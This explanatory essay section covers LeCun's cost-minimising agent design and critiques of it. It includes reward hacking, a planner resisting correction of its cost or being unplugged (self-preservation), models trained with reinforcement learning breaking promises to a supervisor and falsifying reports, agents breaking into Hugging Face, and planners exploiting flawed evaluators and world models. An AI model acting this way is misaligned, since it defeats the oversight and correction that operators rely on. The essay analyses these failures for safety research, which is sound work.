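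Developers respond by adding rewards that detect exploits. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained an artifact detector and combined it with the original reward, which made pictures more realistic. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes two kinds of check. The first examines a single picture for faults such as garbled text that nobody requested, which some reward models encourage. The second compares the picture with one that the frozen base model made from the same prompt, to find faults that a single picture doesn't reveal.

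Like MIRA's penalty, the comparison uses the base model as a reference, but a checker can test for particular kinds of damage instead of penalising every difference from that model.

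## LeCun's proposal for machines that minimise a built-in cost

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the 2006 tutorial on energy-based learning, wants to build a whole agent around an energy function instead of adding one to a finished generator. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions, gives each predicted future an energy, and acts on the plan with the lowest total. LeCun expected working out the details to take many years.

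### How the agent would choose an action

A perception module condenses the sensor readings into a description of the current state, s[0]. A second network, the world model, predicts the state that would follow from an action:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

Repeating this gives the states that a whole sequence of actions would produce. A cost module computes an energy C for each state, and the plan's energy is the sum

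F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

An actor module then changes the actions to lower F. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, it can follow the slope of F back through the world model. For choices such as turning left or right, it may have to search through the alternatives. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns the world model and part of the cost from experience.

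The energy of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

The intrinsic cost, IC, is a fixed function that measures the agent's immediate "discomfort". The critic, TC, is a trained network that predicts later intrinsic costs, so the planner doesn't have to simulate every step of the distant future. The agent stores past states with their intrinsic costs, and the critic learns to predict from a stored state the intrinsic cost some time later.

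Both parts are weighted sums of simpler terms, each meant to produce one drive. LeCun suggests that energy could be low when a robot is standing up, has a full battery, meets a new situation or perceives joy in nearby people, and high when it is near a fire or wielding a dangerous tool. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as a source of intrinsic cost.

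The world model has a separate energy, which is low when a predicted future fits what the agent then observes. This energy measures how plausible a future is, while the cost measures how desirable it is. The model predicts an abstract description of the future instead of its pixels, so it doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree. LeCun calls this design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The model learns mostly from video, without any reward. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) advised against contrastive training because it works poorly when the data have many dimensions. He prefers methods that limit how much of the landscape can have low energy.

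### What changes besides the sign

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that the intrinsic cost is mathematically equivalent to a reward with the opposite sign. In most reinforcement learning, though, the reward comes from the environment, and the system has to try an action to find out its reward. LeCun's agent contains the cost function, so it can calculate the cost of driving too fast round a bend, and which change to the steering would reduce it, without trying either. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, give this as a main difference from reinforcement learning.

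The agent also searches at the time of use, and it looks for the minimum cost instead of sampling. No base model of ordinary behaviour constrains the search. The world model predicts what an action would cause, but not whether a person would ever take it. Unless a designer adds it, the agent therefore has nothing like the protection that a KL penalty or a small number of samples gives a language model. Its safety depends on the cost and on the accuracy of the predictions.

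### Safety by design

LeCun divides the planner's cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to a goal, and guardrail objectives, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". He wants systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

The argument is strongest when compared with how chatbots learn restraint. A chatbot learns from examples, and its developers can't be sure that it will show the same restraint when a prompt is unlike any of them. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says that there will always be questions outside the training set, however many the developers cover. A planner with guardrails would compute the guardrail functions for every plan it considers, including plans for situations that nobody foresaw. A user could give it a new task but couldn't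 change those functions by rewording the request. A plan that violated a guardrail would have higher energy, so the search would favour another plan.

The guardrails apply to every predicted state along the way, so an agent can't make up for a dangerous route by arriving at a harmless destination. Each level of planning would also have its own guardrails. In LeCun's example, a traveller in New York wants to get to Paris. The top level of the plan is to go to the airport, a lower level is to take a taxi, and a still lower one is to get to the street. Guardrails at the lower levels would rule out reckless driving, even if the plan to "get to the airport" looked harmless.

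The planner can also account for uncertainty. Suppose a robot has to carry coffee across a room, where each step costs 1 and hitting someone costs 100. The direct route takes 4 steps and has a 2% chance of a collision. A detour takes 7 steps with no risk of collision, so it always costs 7. The direct route costs 4 + 0.02 × 100 = 6 on average, so a robot that minimises the average cost takes it. But the direct route costs 104 if there is a collision, so a robot that minimises the worst-case cost takes the detour. In his lecture, LeCun allows for either kind of planning.

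LeCun contrasts his proposal with language models, which he called "doomed" in 2024. He argued that if each new token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, that is 37%. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so it doesn't apply to a model that corrects its mistakes. By 2026 LeCun acknowledged that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, which he considers a very primitive form of the search he has in mind.

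### Gaps in the guardrails

The guardrails are soft constraints in a weighted sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them. In the 2022 paper, a module called the configurator also changes the weights so that the agent can concentrate on different goals at different times. If it cut the weight on collisions to a hundredth, the direct route's cost would be at most 5, and even the robot that plans for the worst case would take it. Making a guardrail function immutable therefore gives little protection if its weight can fall to zero. A designer could fix the guardrails' weights as well, but LeCun calls the configurator "the most mysterious" part of his proposal. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that he specifies neither the guardrail terms nor how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

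The agent also doesn't always plan. It has only one world model, which can work on one task at a time, so LeCun gives it fast policy modules that go directly from a state to an action. A policy module learns by imitating the results of planning, much as a driver's deliberate actions become habits. When the agent acts through a policy module, it uses neither the world model nor the cost. The claim that it can't act without satisfying its guardrails is therefore true at most while it is planning.

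A guardrail can also respond only to what the state description contains. Meta AI explains that a JEPA may discard information that is hard to predict. That is sensible for the movement of leaves, but LeCun told Manyika that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones. A description that works well for predicting traffic could omit the small movements that show a pedestrian is about to step into the road, and the guardrail could not then detect the danger.

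LeCun remains confident that people can control such machines. He told Manyika that even if AI systems become better researchers than people, "we will still be their boss." In October 2026, he said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with rogue agents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei 'deluded'*. The incidents included the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to isolate the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

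Better sandboxes would have helped. But if LeCun is right about the agents, the incident is also a warning about his own design, which is meant to do exactly what its objective specifies. A planner built this way would have avoided the break-in only if someone had thought to assign a high cost to breaking in.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to LeCun in 2023 that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. Some of the drives LeCun suggests would put the agent in conflict with its operators. A robot whose intrinsic cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to stop people unplugging it, and one that seeks new experiences has a reason to resist confinement.

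Removing those drives wouldn't solve the problem. An agent may need curiosity to learn. Almost any other goal also creates a similar incentive, since a robot whose goal is to design a better solar cell can't do so while switched off. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals.

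LeCun's answer would presumably be the social drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. Byrnes doubts that these would reliably override the other drives when they conflict, and he doesn't think anyone knows how to program them. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would be implemented. In his version, people rate video frames for how happy and friendly the humans in them seem, a network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

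That network is an evaluator like those in the earlier sections, and an agent could exploit it. Byrnes imagines a robot that keeps people on a heroin drip while they thank it for its kindness. In another example, which Roman Leventov quotes in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), the agent enjoys films of happy people and starts making its own. It then finds that certain textures trick the network into giving extremely good scores. Direct noise optimisation has already exploited image evaluators in a similar way, producing high-scoring pictures that left out what the user asked for.

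Byrnes argues more broadly that planning tends to select for such errors. Suppose the coffee robot finds a third route that takes 5 steps and goes through a curtain. A child is standing behind the curtain, but the perception module misses them and the world model predicts no collision. The route has an energy of 5 both on average and in the predicted worst case, so the robot would choose it over the direct route and the detour under either rule. Planning for the worst case doesn't help when the predictions leave out the danger.

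As with best-of-n, the more candidates the planner examines, the more likely it is to find a dangerous plan that the cost wrongly assigns a low energy. The planner cannot distinguish such an error from an ingenious solution, because both have unusually low energy.

Experience corrects errors in the critic more easily than errors in the intrinsic cost. If the critic wrongly expects a plan to go well, the agent carries it out, registers a high intrinsic cost and trains the critic on the result. This is similar to training an evaluator on exploits found by a search, except that the agent must first make each mistake in the real world. Errors in the intrinsic cost aren't corrected this way. When the robot watches its doctored films, its intrinsic cost really is low, so the critic learns to predict a low cost for watching more of them.

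One possible remedy is to penalise unfamiliar plans, as Yu and colleagues did with unusual answers from a language model. Byrnes sees some promise in this but warns that an obvious version would also stop the agent from learning and inventing things, which LeCun wants it to do.

### Leventov's answer

Leventov proposes adding a module, the Altruism Controller, which would record how much of a plan's appeal comes from social drives and how much from self-interested ones such as gathering power or resources. The normal balance depends on the context. Saving energy and reducing uncertainty may reasonably dominate when a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, but when it plans a whole day around people, their happiness should matter more. If self-interest had an unusually large influence for the context, or the situation was completely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider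 at a higher level or reconfigure its actor.

This addresses the worry that selfish drives could prevail unnoticed, but it does much less to guard against a flawed measure of kindness. Suppose the heroin plan gets 90% of its appeal from the social terms, because the people keep thanking the robot. The controller would then classify the plan as exceptionally altruistic. To flag it, the controller would have to recognise the situation as new, which is difficult for a learned system when the situation is unlike its training data.

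Leventov suggests addressing the flawed measure itself with additional critics that judge whether a plan shows a sound grasp of subjects such as ethics, psychology and the philosophy of science. He admits that people disagree about these subjects and training such critics might not work. Byrnes replies that even if only one person's opinion mattered, he would have no idea what code to write.

Leventov doesn't claim that his design is provably safe, and observes that RLHF isn't either. He accepts that an agent able to tamper with itself could alter any module, including the supposedly immutable cost. But he questions whether complete obedience is desirable, since a perfectly obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands. This is a reasonable objection to obedience as a goal, but it doesn't help with specifying the cost.

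### Training on a reward and planning with a cost

A model trained on a reward doesn't necessarily try to obtain that reward, as Alex Turner pointed out in 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner in explaining that a model can consistently earn reward without having any internal concept of it. The paper also describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead.

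In LeCun's design, a planner computes its cost at every decision and looks for actions that lower it. If the coin's position were part of the cost and the world model predicted it correctly, moving the coin would change the plan immediately. Planning this way removes one source of failure, the gap between the objective used in training and whatever the trained model has learned to pursue. But if the cost is mistaken, the planner still minimises it in new situations, where a trained policy might have kept to harmless habits.

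Reward-trained models can also come to pursue their reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by changing what models believed about their grader, the automatic process that scores their outputs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents never described how a model behaved, so neither copy had examples to imitate.

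The test works only if the two parties want opposite things. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt that style because it assumes users like it too. If the model also learns from the documents that someone else wants the opposite, following the grader is harder to explain as an attempt to please that person.

Højmark and colleagues then had the models promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though they could finish the task only by using it. The models came from an early and a late stage of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, in a run without safety training.

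| What the documents say | Early model: broke promise | Late model: broke promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the individual rates. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early model, perhaps because their many mentions of honesty made it more prominent. The late model's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

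The team also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, using 36 fine-tuned copies at each of four stages of training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader grew during training, while preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise test, but results were mixed on two other main tests.

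The method also detected a change in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists. The shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about its reward, though the rise during ordinary training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. Like LeCun's planner, such a model adapts its behaviour to a proxy, but nobody wrote the proxy into the model. Højmark and colleagues needed dozens of fine-tuned copies to estimate how much the grader influenced the model, whereas an engineer could read the intrinsic cost of LeCun's agent directly.

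### Inspecting and repairing the cost

Reading the cost doesn't reveal what the agent will do to minimise it. A term for the joy of people nearby looks benign, but the planner could satisfy it by giving them heroin. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* therefore argues that the main advantage is being able to inspect the agent's plans. Before the agent acts, a separate program could check the predicted states and reject any plan that leads to a catastrophe. An operator who knew about the child could stop the coffee robot at the curtain.

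This only works if people can interpret the predicted states. Some commenters on that essay doubted they could, because the states are described by lists of numbers that a network has learned, and dividing the system into labelled modules doesn't guarantee that each one does only what its label describes. The essay replies that each of a planner's actions at least has a clear cause, the low-cost state it was expected to bring about. A policy network offers no such starting point. The check must also use information that the cost leaves out, or it will approve the same mistakes. The essay acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to evade the check.

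Repair should be easier too, since the planner would use a corrected cost at its next decision. Retraining a reward-seeking model is less certain to work. Højmark and colleagues worry that it would only teach the model what the grader rewards in particular settings, leaving its underlying preferences unchanged. Engineers would still have to retrain LeCun's critic, which will have learned to predict the old cost, and the fast policies, which will have learned to imitate plans based on it.

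LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning or "external modifications", because changes could lead to bad behaviour. This would stop attackers from altering the cost, but it would also stop engineers from correcting a mistake in it. Even if engineers could change the cost, the agent might resist, because it judges every future by its present cost. If engineers plan to remove its drive for a full battery, it may predict that its battery will be empty more often and give that future a high energy. A capable planner would then have a reason to prevent the change, unless its cost also included a term for accepting correction. Byrnes says that nobody knows how to write such a term.

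## Planning by minimising distance to a goal in a learned world model

Since 2022, researchers have built and tested the planning part of LeCun's design, though without its guardrails or built-in drives. A user gives the planner a picture of the result they want, such as a cup on the far side of a table. A plan's energy is the distance between that picture and the outcome that a learned world model predicts. The planners minimise this energy at the time of use, as LeCun's agent would. They are not trained on a reward, and no base model constrains their plans.

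### From a goal picture to an action

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use the method in a simple form. An encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, describes both the current camera image and the goal picture. A second network has learned from recordings how the description changes after each action. The energy of a sequence of T actions is

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ ẑ_T − z_g ‖²,

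where ẑ_T is the predicted description after the last action and z_g is the description of the goal. The planner carries out the first few actions of the best sequence it finds and then replans. On a task called Wall, in which a dot has to pass through a door into the next room, replanning raised success from 74% to 96%.

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) use the same energy but train the encoder and predictor together. Their model, LeWM, is small enough to train on one graphics card in a few hours.

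*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tests the approach on real robot arms, using a "goal-conditioned energy function". Its world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from about 62 hours of robot video without labels showing which attempts had succeeded. In two laboratories new to the model, the arm always reached a requested position. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of 20 trials and a box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for a model trained to imitate recorded actions. For the cup and box tasks, the user had to supply three pictures, one for each stage.

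The paper also plots the energy of different movements in one reaching task. The lowest-energy movement went in the right direction but only about half as far as the correct one. Replanning can make up for an error like this, because the arm moves again.

*RoboJEPA* (2026) trains a similar model on a much larger collection of robot demonstrations and plans in the same way. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a model whose training objective also scores the plans, people wrote the cost by hand after training in every deployed model of this type. A bad plan can therefore have a low energy, either because the model mispredicts the outcome or because the distance is a poor measure of what the user wants.

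### One round of the cross-entropy method

Most of these planners look for low energy with the cross-entropy method, which doesn't need gradients. The program keeps a bell curve over possible action sequences. In each round it

1. draws 300 sequences from the bell curve,
2. uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and computes the distance from the goal,
3. keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest energy,
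4. resets the mean and spread of the bell curve to those of the 30.

The next round draws from the new curve. After 30 rounds, the program returns the mean as its plan. (These are the usual settings for DINO-WM and LeWM. V-JEPA 2-AC uses 800 samples and 10 rounds, which takes 16 seconds per action.)

Suppose a dot has to move 2 metres and the plan is a single number. The first bell curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and six draws from it give −1.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.6. If the program keeps the best two, 1.2 and 1.6, the next curve has mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.2. This curve is much narrower, and its centre is most of the way to the goal.

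A single round resembles a quantiliser with q = 0.1, since it keeps the top tenth of a fairly ordinary set of actions. But each later round starts from the actions the previous round kept, so 30 rounds leave little of a quantiliser's protection.

### More search, worse plans

Researchers usually report a planner's success rate with replanning, which can hide a search that ends with a bad plan. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, instead used models that other teams had released, ran a single search on each problem, and carried out the current plan in a simulator after every round.

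On 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted energy kept falling, but the true energy, the same distance computed from the picture after the plan has run, reached its minimum early and then rose. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with language models and learned reward models.

The final plan failed on 64 (52%) of the 122 Wall problems that the plan from at least one round had solved. Tian and colleagues call this share the adversarial rate, after the altered images that fool classifiers. They measured it for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which averages the candidates, weighting those with lower energy more heavily, instead of keeping a fixed number. The last two columns show the final plan's success with and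 without their remedy, the round-trip check.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems that the final plan fails | Success | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher (robot arm) | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube (moving a cube) | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
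| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT (pushing a block) | Cross-entropy | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom (navigation) | Cross-entropy | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze (maze) | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

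Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The size of the loss depended heavily on the task.

A candidate can have a low predicted energy because it is a good plan or because the model underestimates its distance from the goal. Early in the search, candidates differ a lot in real quality, so selection mostly favours good plans. Later, nearly all of them appear to end close to the goal, and the remaining differences are largely prediction errors. Tian and colleagues measured this on Wall by running 50 candidates from the same round in the simulator. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted energy between two candidates carried over to their true energies at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20.

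One precaution is to keep actions within the range of the training data. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner similarly limits each movement to about 13 centimetres, because the model has seen few large movements. On Wall, this kind of limit reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success to 52%. On Cube, it left the adversarial rate at 16%, because the adversarial plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The limit also slightly lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom.

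### Why the predictions don't reveal a bad plan

The program could reject a bad plan before acting if the model's predictions contained some sign that the plan was bad. Tian and colleagues tested several candidate signs on problems that the search had already solved, where each later plan either still worked or had gone wrong. They scored each sign by how well it separated the plans that still worked from those that had gone wrong, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

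| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted energy | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other tests for unusual predictions | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores depend only on the predicted future, which the search has already selected for resembling the goal. The goal is an ordinary scene, so the prediction looks ordinary too. On Wall, the predicted end of every bad plan but one was as close to the training data as a real picture would be. Tian and colleagues could compare an earlier plan that worked with a final plan that failed on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. The failing plan had the lower predicted energy on all of them, so choosing between the two by energy would have picked the wrong plan every time.

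*D-JEPA* (2026) found a related weakness in two world models. The planner has to choose among the four candidates with the lowest predicted costs, but among these four, the rank correlation between predicted and simulator costs was below 0.13.

### Reading the actions back

Plans have an advantage over doctored pictures because they come with a list of actions. The round-trip check uses a small network, trained on real recordings, to estimate what the agent did between two successive descriptions of the scene. During planning, the program applies this network to the predicted descriptions and compares its estimates with the planned actions.

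Each prediction covers a block of five actions, and different blocks can have the same result. For example, moving right three times and then waiting twice ends in the same place as waiting twice first. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the actions in a block. On TwoRoom it predicted this sum almost perfectly, but a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average. A check on individual actions would penalise many good plans for differences that the pictures don't show.

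Suppose the planned movements in a block add up to 12, but the predicted change looks like those that a total of 6 produced in the recordings. The squared mismatch for that block is 36. Let r(a) be the average mismatch over a plan a. The program then minimises

E(a) + β · (spread of E / spread of r) · r(a),

where both spreads are standard deviations over the current candidates. The ratio puts the two terms on a common scale, and the designer chooses β. This is a soft constraint, so it doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to raise the energy of a bad plan by more than the model's error lowered it.

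On Wall, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where Tian and colleagues measured it. Early stopping gave 56% success even at the best possible stopping point, and penalising disagreement among five versions of the world model gave 61%.

The check helps less when the planner can replan. It raised success from 70% to 81% on Cube, but only from 88% to 89% on Wall. The standard Wall procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the decline begins.

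The check is also a proxy, and a longer search can make it less effective. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check dropped to 65%, though it stayed about the same on Cube and TwoRoom. For the six combinations that seldom lost a solved problem, the check brought no significant gain and lowered the measured success rate in five. Tian and colleagues recommend using those planners without the check. Finding out which planners need it, and choosing β, requires testing plans on some problems.

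Predictions can be consistent with actions and still be wrong. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can learn to infer actions very accurately from a model's own predictions and then fail on real transitions. The model receives the action as an input, so it can leave traces of it in the prediction that have no counterpart in the world. Tian and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem by training on real recordings. Even so, a coffee robot's plan to walk through a curtain with a child behind it would probably pass the consistency check, because the planned steps match the predicted movement.

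### The flaw behind the failures on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced DINO-WM's high adversarial rate on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. For each unit of action, the dot moves two units in the pictures but only one in the stored positions, which the model also receives. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the true change in position. Its prediction error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake. The search found plans with actions that were too large, which the model predicted would succeed but which failed in the simulator.

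Further training on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. In a smaller test of 50 problems, success was 84% after training on the corrected labels and 42% after the same amount of training on the original ones, so extra training alone didn't explain the improvement. The round-trip check provided most of the same benefit without requiring anyone to know about the mistake.

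The flaw came from a bookkeeping error in the data, not from the distance formula. The error made certain bad plans look excellent, and a stronger search was better at finding them.

### Penalising unfamiliar transitions

Planners that maximise a reward have the same problem. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning as "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In one of their examples, a planner had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. It found abrupt valve settings that worked well in the learned model, but in the simulated plant the results were very different and the pressure exceeded its 300-kilopascal limit.

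How much the planners exploited the learned model depended on the task and the search method. On Cartpole, which has few possible actions, the model was accurate and the planners didn't exploit it. On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a planner that followed the gradient failed completely, while the cross-entropy method did better.

In a follow-up, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, added an energy for unfamiliar events. If an action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, the planner maximises the sum over the plan of

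r(s, a) − α · E(s, a, s′).

The energy E is low for transitions like those in the training data. A network learns E from real transitions with random noise added, and training adjusts the energy so that reducing it moves a noisy transition back towards the original. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures in much the same way. The extra term gives the planner a kind of base model, although the planner still searches for the plan with the best total instead of sampling.

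With this penalty, predicted and actual rewards on Half-cheetah stayed close. Without it, the planner found plans that were predicted to earn high rewards but did not. The average return rose from 10,955 without the penalty to 13,052 with it, but both figures have standard deviations of about 2,800, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Returns did not improve on three simpler tasks.

This success is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that unusual-looking predictions don't reveal bad plans, because those tests covered only predicted states. This energy scores each action together with the states before and after it, as the round-trip check does, so it can flag an ordinary state that the planned action would not normally lead to.

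### Planners that follow the gradient

A planner can also follow the gradient of the energy back through the world model. This is much faster than drawing hundreds of candidates, but it makes the model's errors easier to exploit, as direct noise optimisation did with image evaluators. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured the true energy of each plan minus its predicted energy. On PointMaze, this gap grew steadily when the planner followed the gradient but was almost zero with the cross-entropy method.

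They suggest that the cross-entropy method is more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues' results qualify this. The method also lost no problems on PointMaze, but on Wall, with the same kind of model, it lost half of those it had solved.

Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of improving the model. The first carried out the planner's plans in a simulator and retrained the model on the outcomes. This raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88% but left it at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall. The second, adversarial training, needs no simulator. It slightly alters recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome from the altered inputs.

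| Task | Following the gradient, after adversarial training | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 76% | 66% |
| PushT | 92% | 92% |

All of these results include replanning, and the gradient method took about a tenth of the time. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother energy landscape with fewer local minima. Retraining on the planner's mistakes had barely changed the landscape's shape. Adversarial training teaches the model something slightly false, because altering an action would really change its outcome. Large alterations made planning worse.

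Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, left the model alone and changed which gradients the planner could use. Their planner, GRASP, adjusts the intermediate states of a plan as well as its actions. A penalty keeps each state close to what the model predicts from the one before:

Σ ‖ F(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1} ‖²,

where F is the world model. This lets the program work on all parts of a long plan at once, but it also opens a new loophole. Psenka and colleagues found that a tiny, meaningless change to a state could make the model predict that doing nothing would lead straight to the goal.

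GRASP therefore blocks the gradient that shows how changing a state would alter the model's next prediction. It keeps the gradient for actions and scores every predicted step on its closeness to the goal. On PushT with 40-step plans, blocking the exploitable state gradient raised success from 46.6% to 59.0%.

Psenka and colleagues prove that a smooth objective that ignores the blocked gradient cannot guarantee that its best solutions obey the model's dynamics. GRASP therefore regularly runs the whole plan through the model and corrects the actions with ordinary gradient steps. Without these corrections, the success rate fell to 1.6%. The full method was slightly worse than the cross-entropy method at 40 steps (59.0% against 61.4%) but better at 60 (26.2% against 7.2%). The paper describes these as success rates "under the learned world model", so they may not show how often the plans would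 work outside it.

### Wrong predictions and wrong goals

These planners can fail even with perfect predictions, because the distance can also be wrong. Suppose a dot is against a wall, and the goal is 1 metre away on the other side but 12 metres away through the door. If the plan is too short to go round, staying at the wall has the lowest energy. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) separated errors in prediction from errors in the distance by replacing the learned predictor with exact dynamics, and found that planning towards distant goals still failed.

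*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) shows how much the choice of distance matters. With LeWM's own distance, planning to faraway goals on TwoRoom succeeded 26% of the time. A measure that tracked straight-line distance almost perfectly raised the success rate to 88%, and one that tracked it less closely reached 98%. The paper explains that planning depends on the number of steps to the goal, which isn't the same as its distance in space. The model's description of the scene may already contain this information. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) gives examples in which the description contains everything needed to rank the plans correctly, but the distance reverses their order.

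The two errors look alike during the search because, in both, the planner finds a plan with very low energy that doesn't do what the user wanted. Searching harder can make the result worse.

They differ once the agent acts. If the model is wrong, the camera shows something other than the prediction, and the measured energy is high. The plan has then failed by its own measure, whereas the boat in CoastRunners really did collect its points. This counts as specification gaming if the proxy is the predicted energy, which the planner minimises, but not if it is the measured energy. Either way, the agent can discover the mistake without a better evaluator by comparing its prediction with what it sees. It can then plan again, which is why replanning helped so much on Wall.

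When the distance is wrong, the model's prediction can still be exactly right. The dot stops at the wall as planned, and the next search may well keep it there. Better data, a more accurate model and the round-trip check would not correct this plan, because only someone who knows that the dot should go through the door can tell that the plan is wrong. LeCun's guardrails would be vulnerable to both errors.
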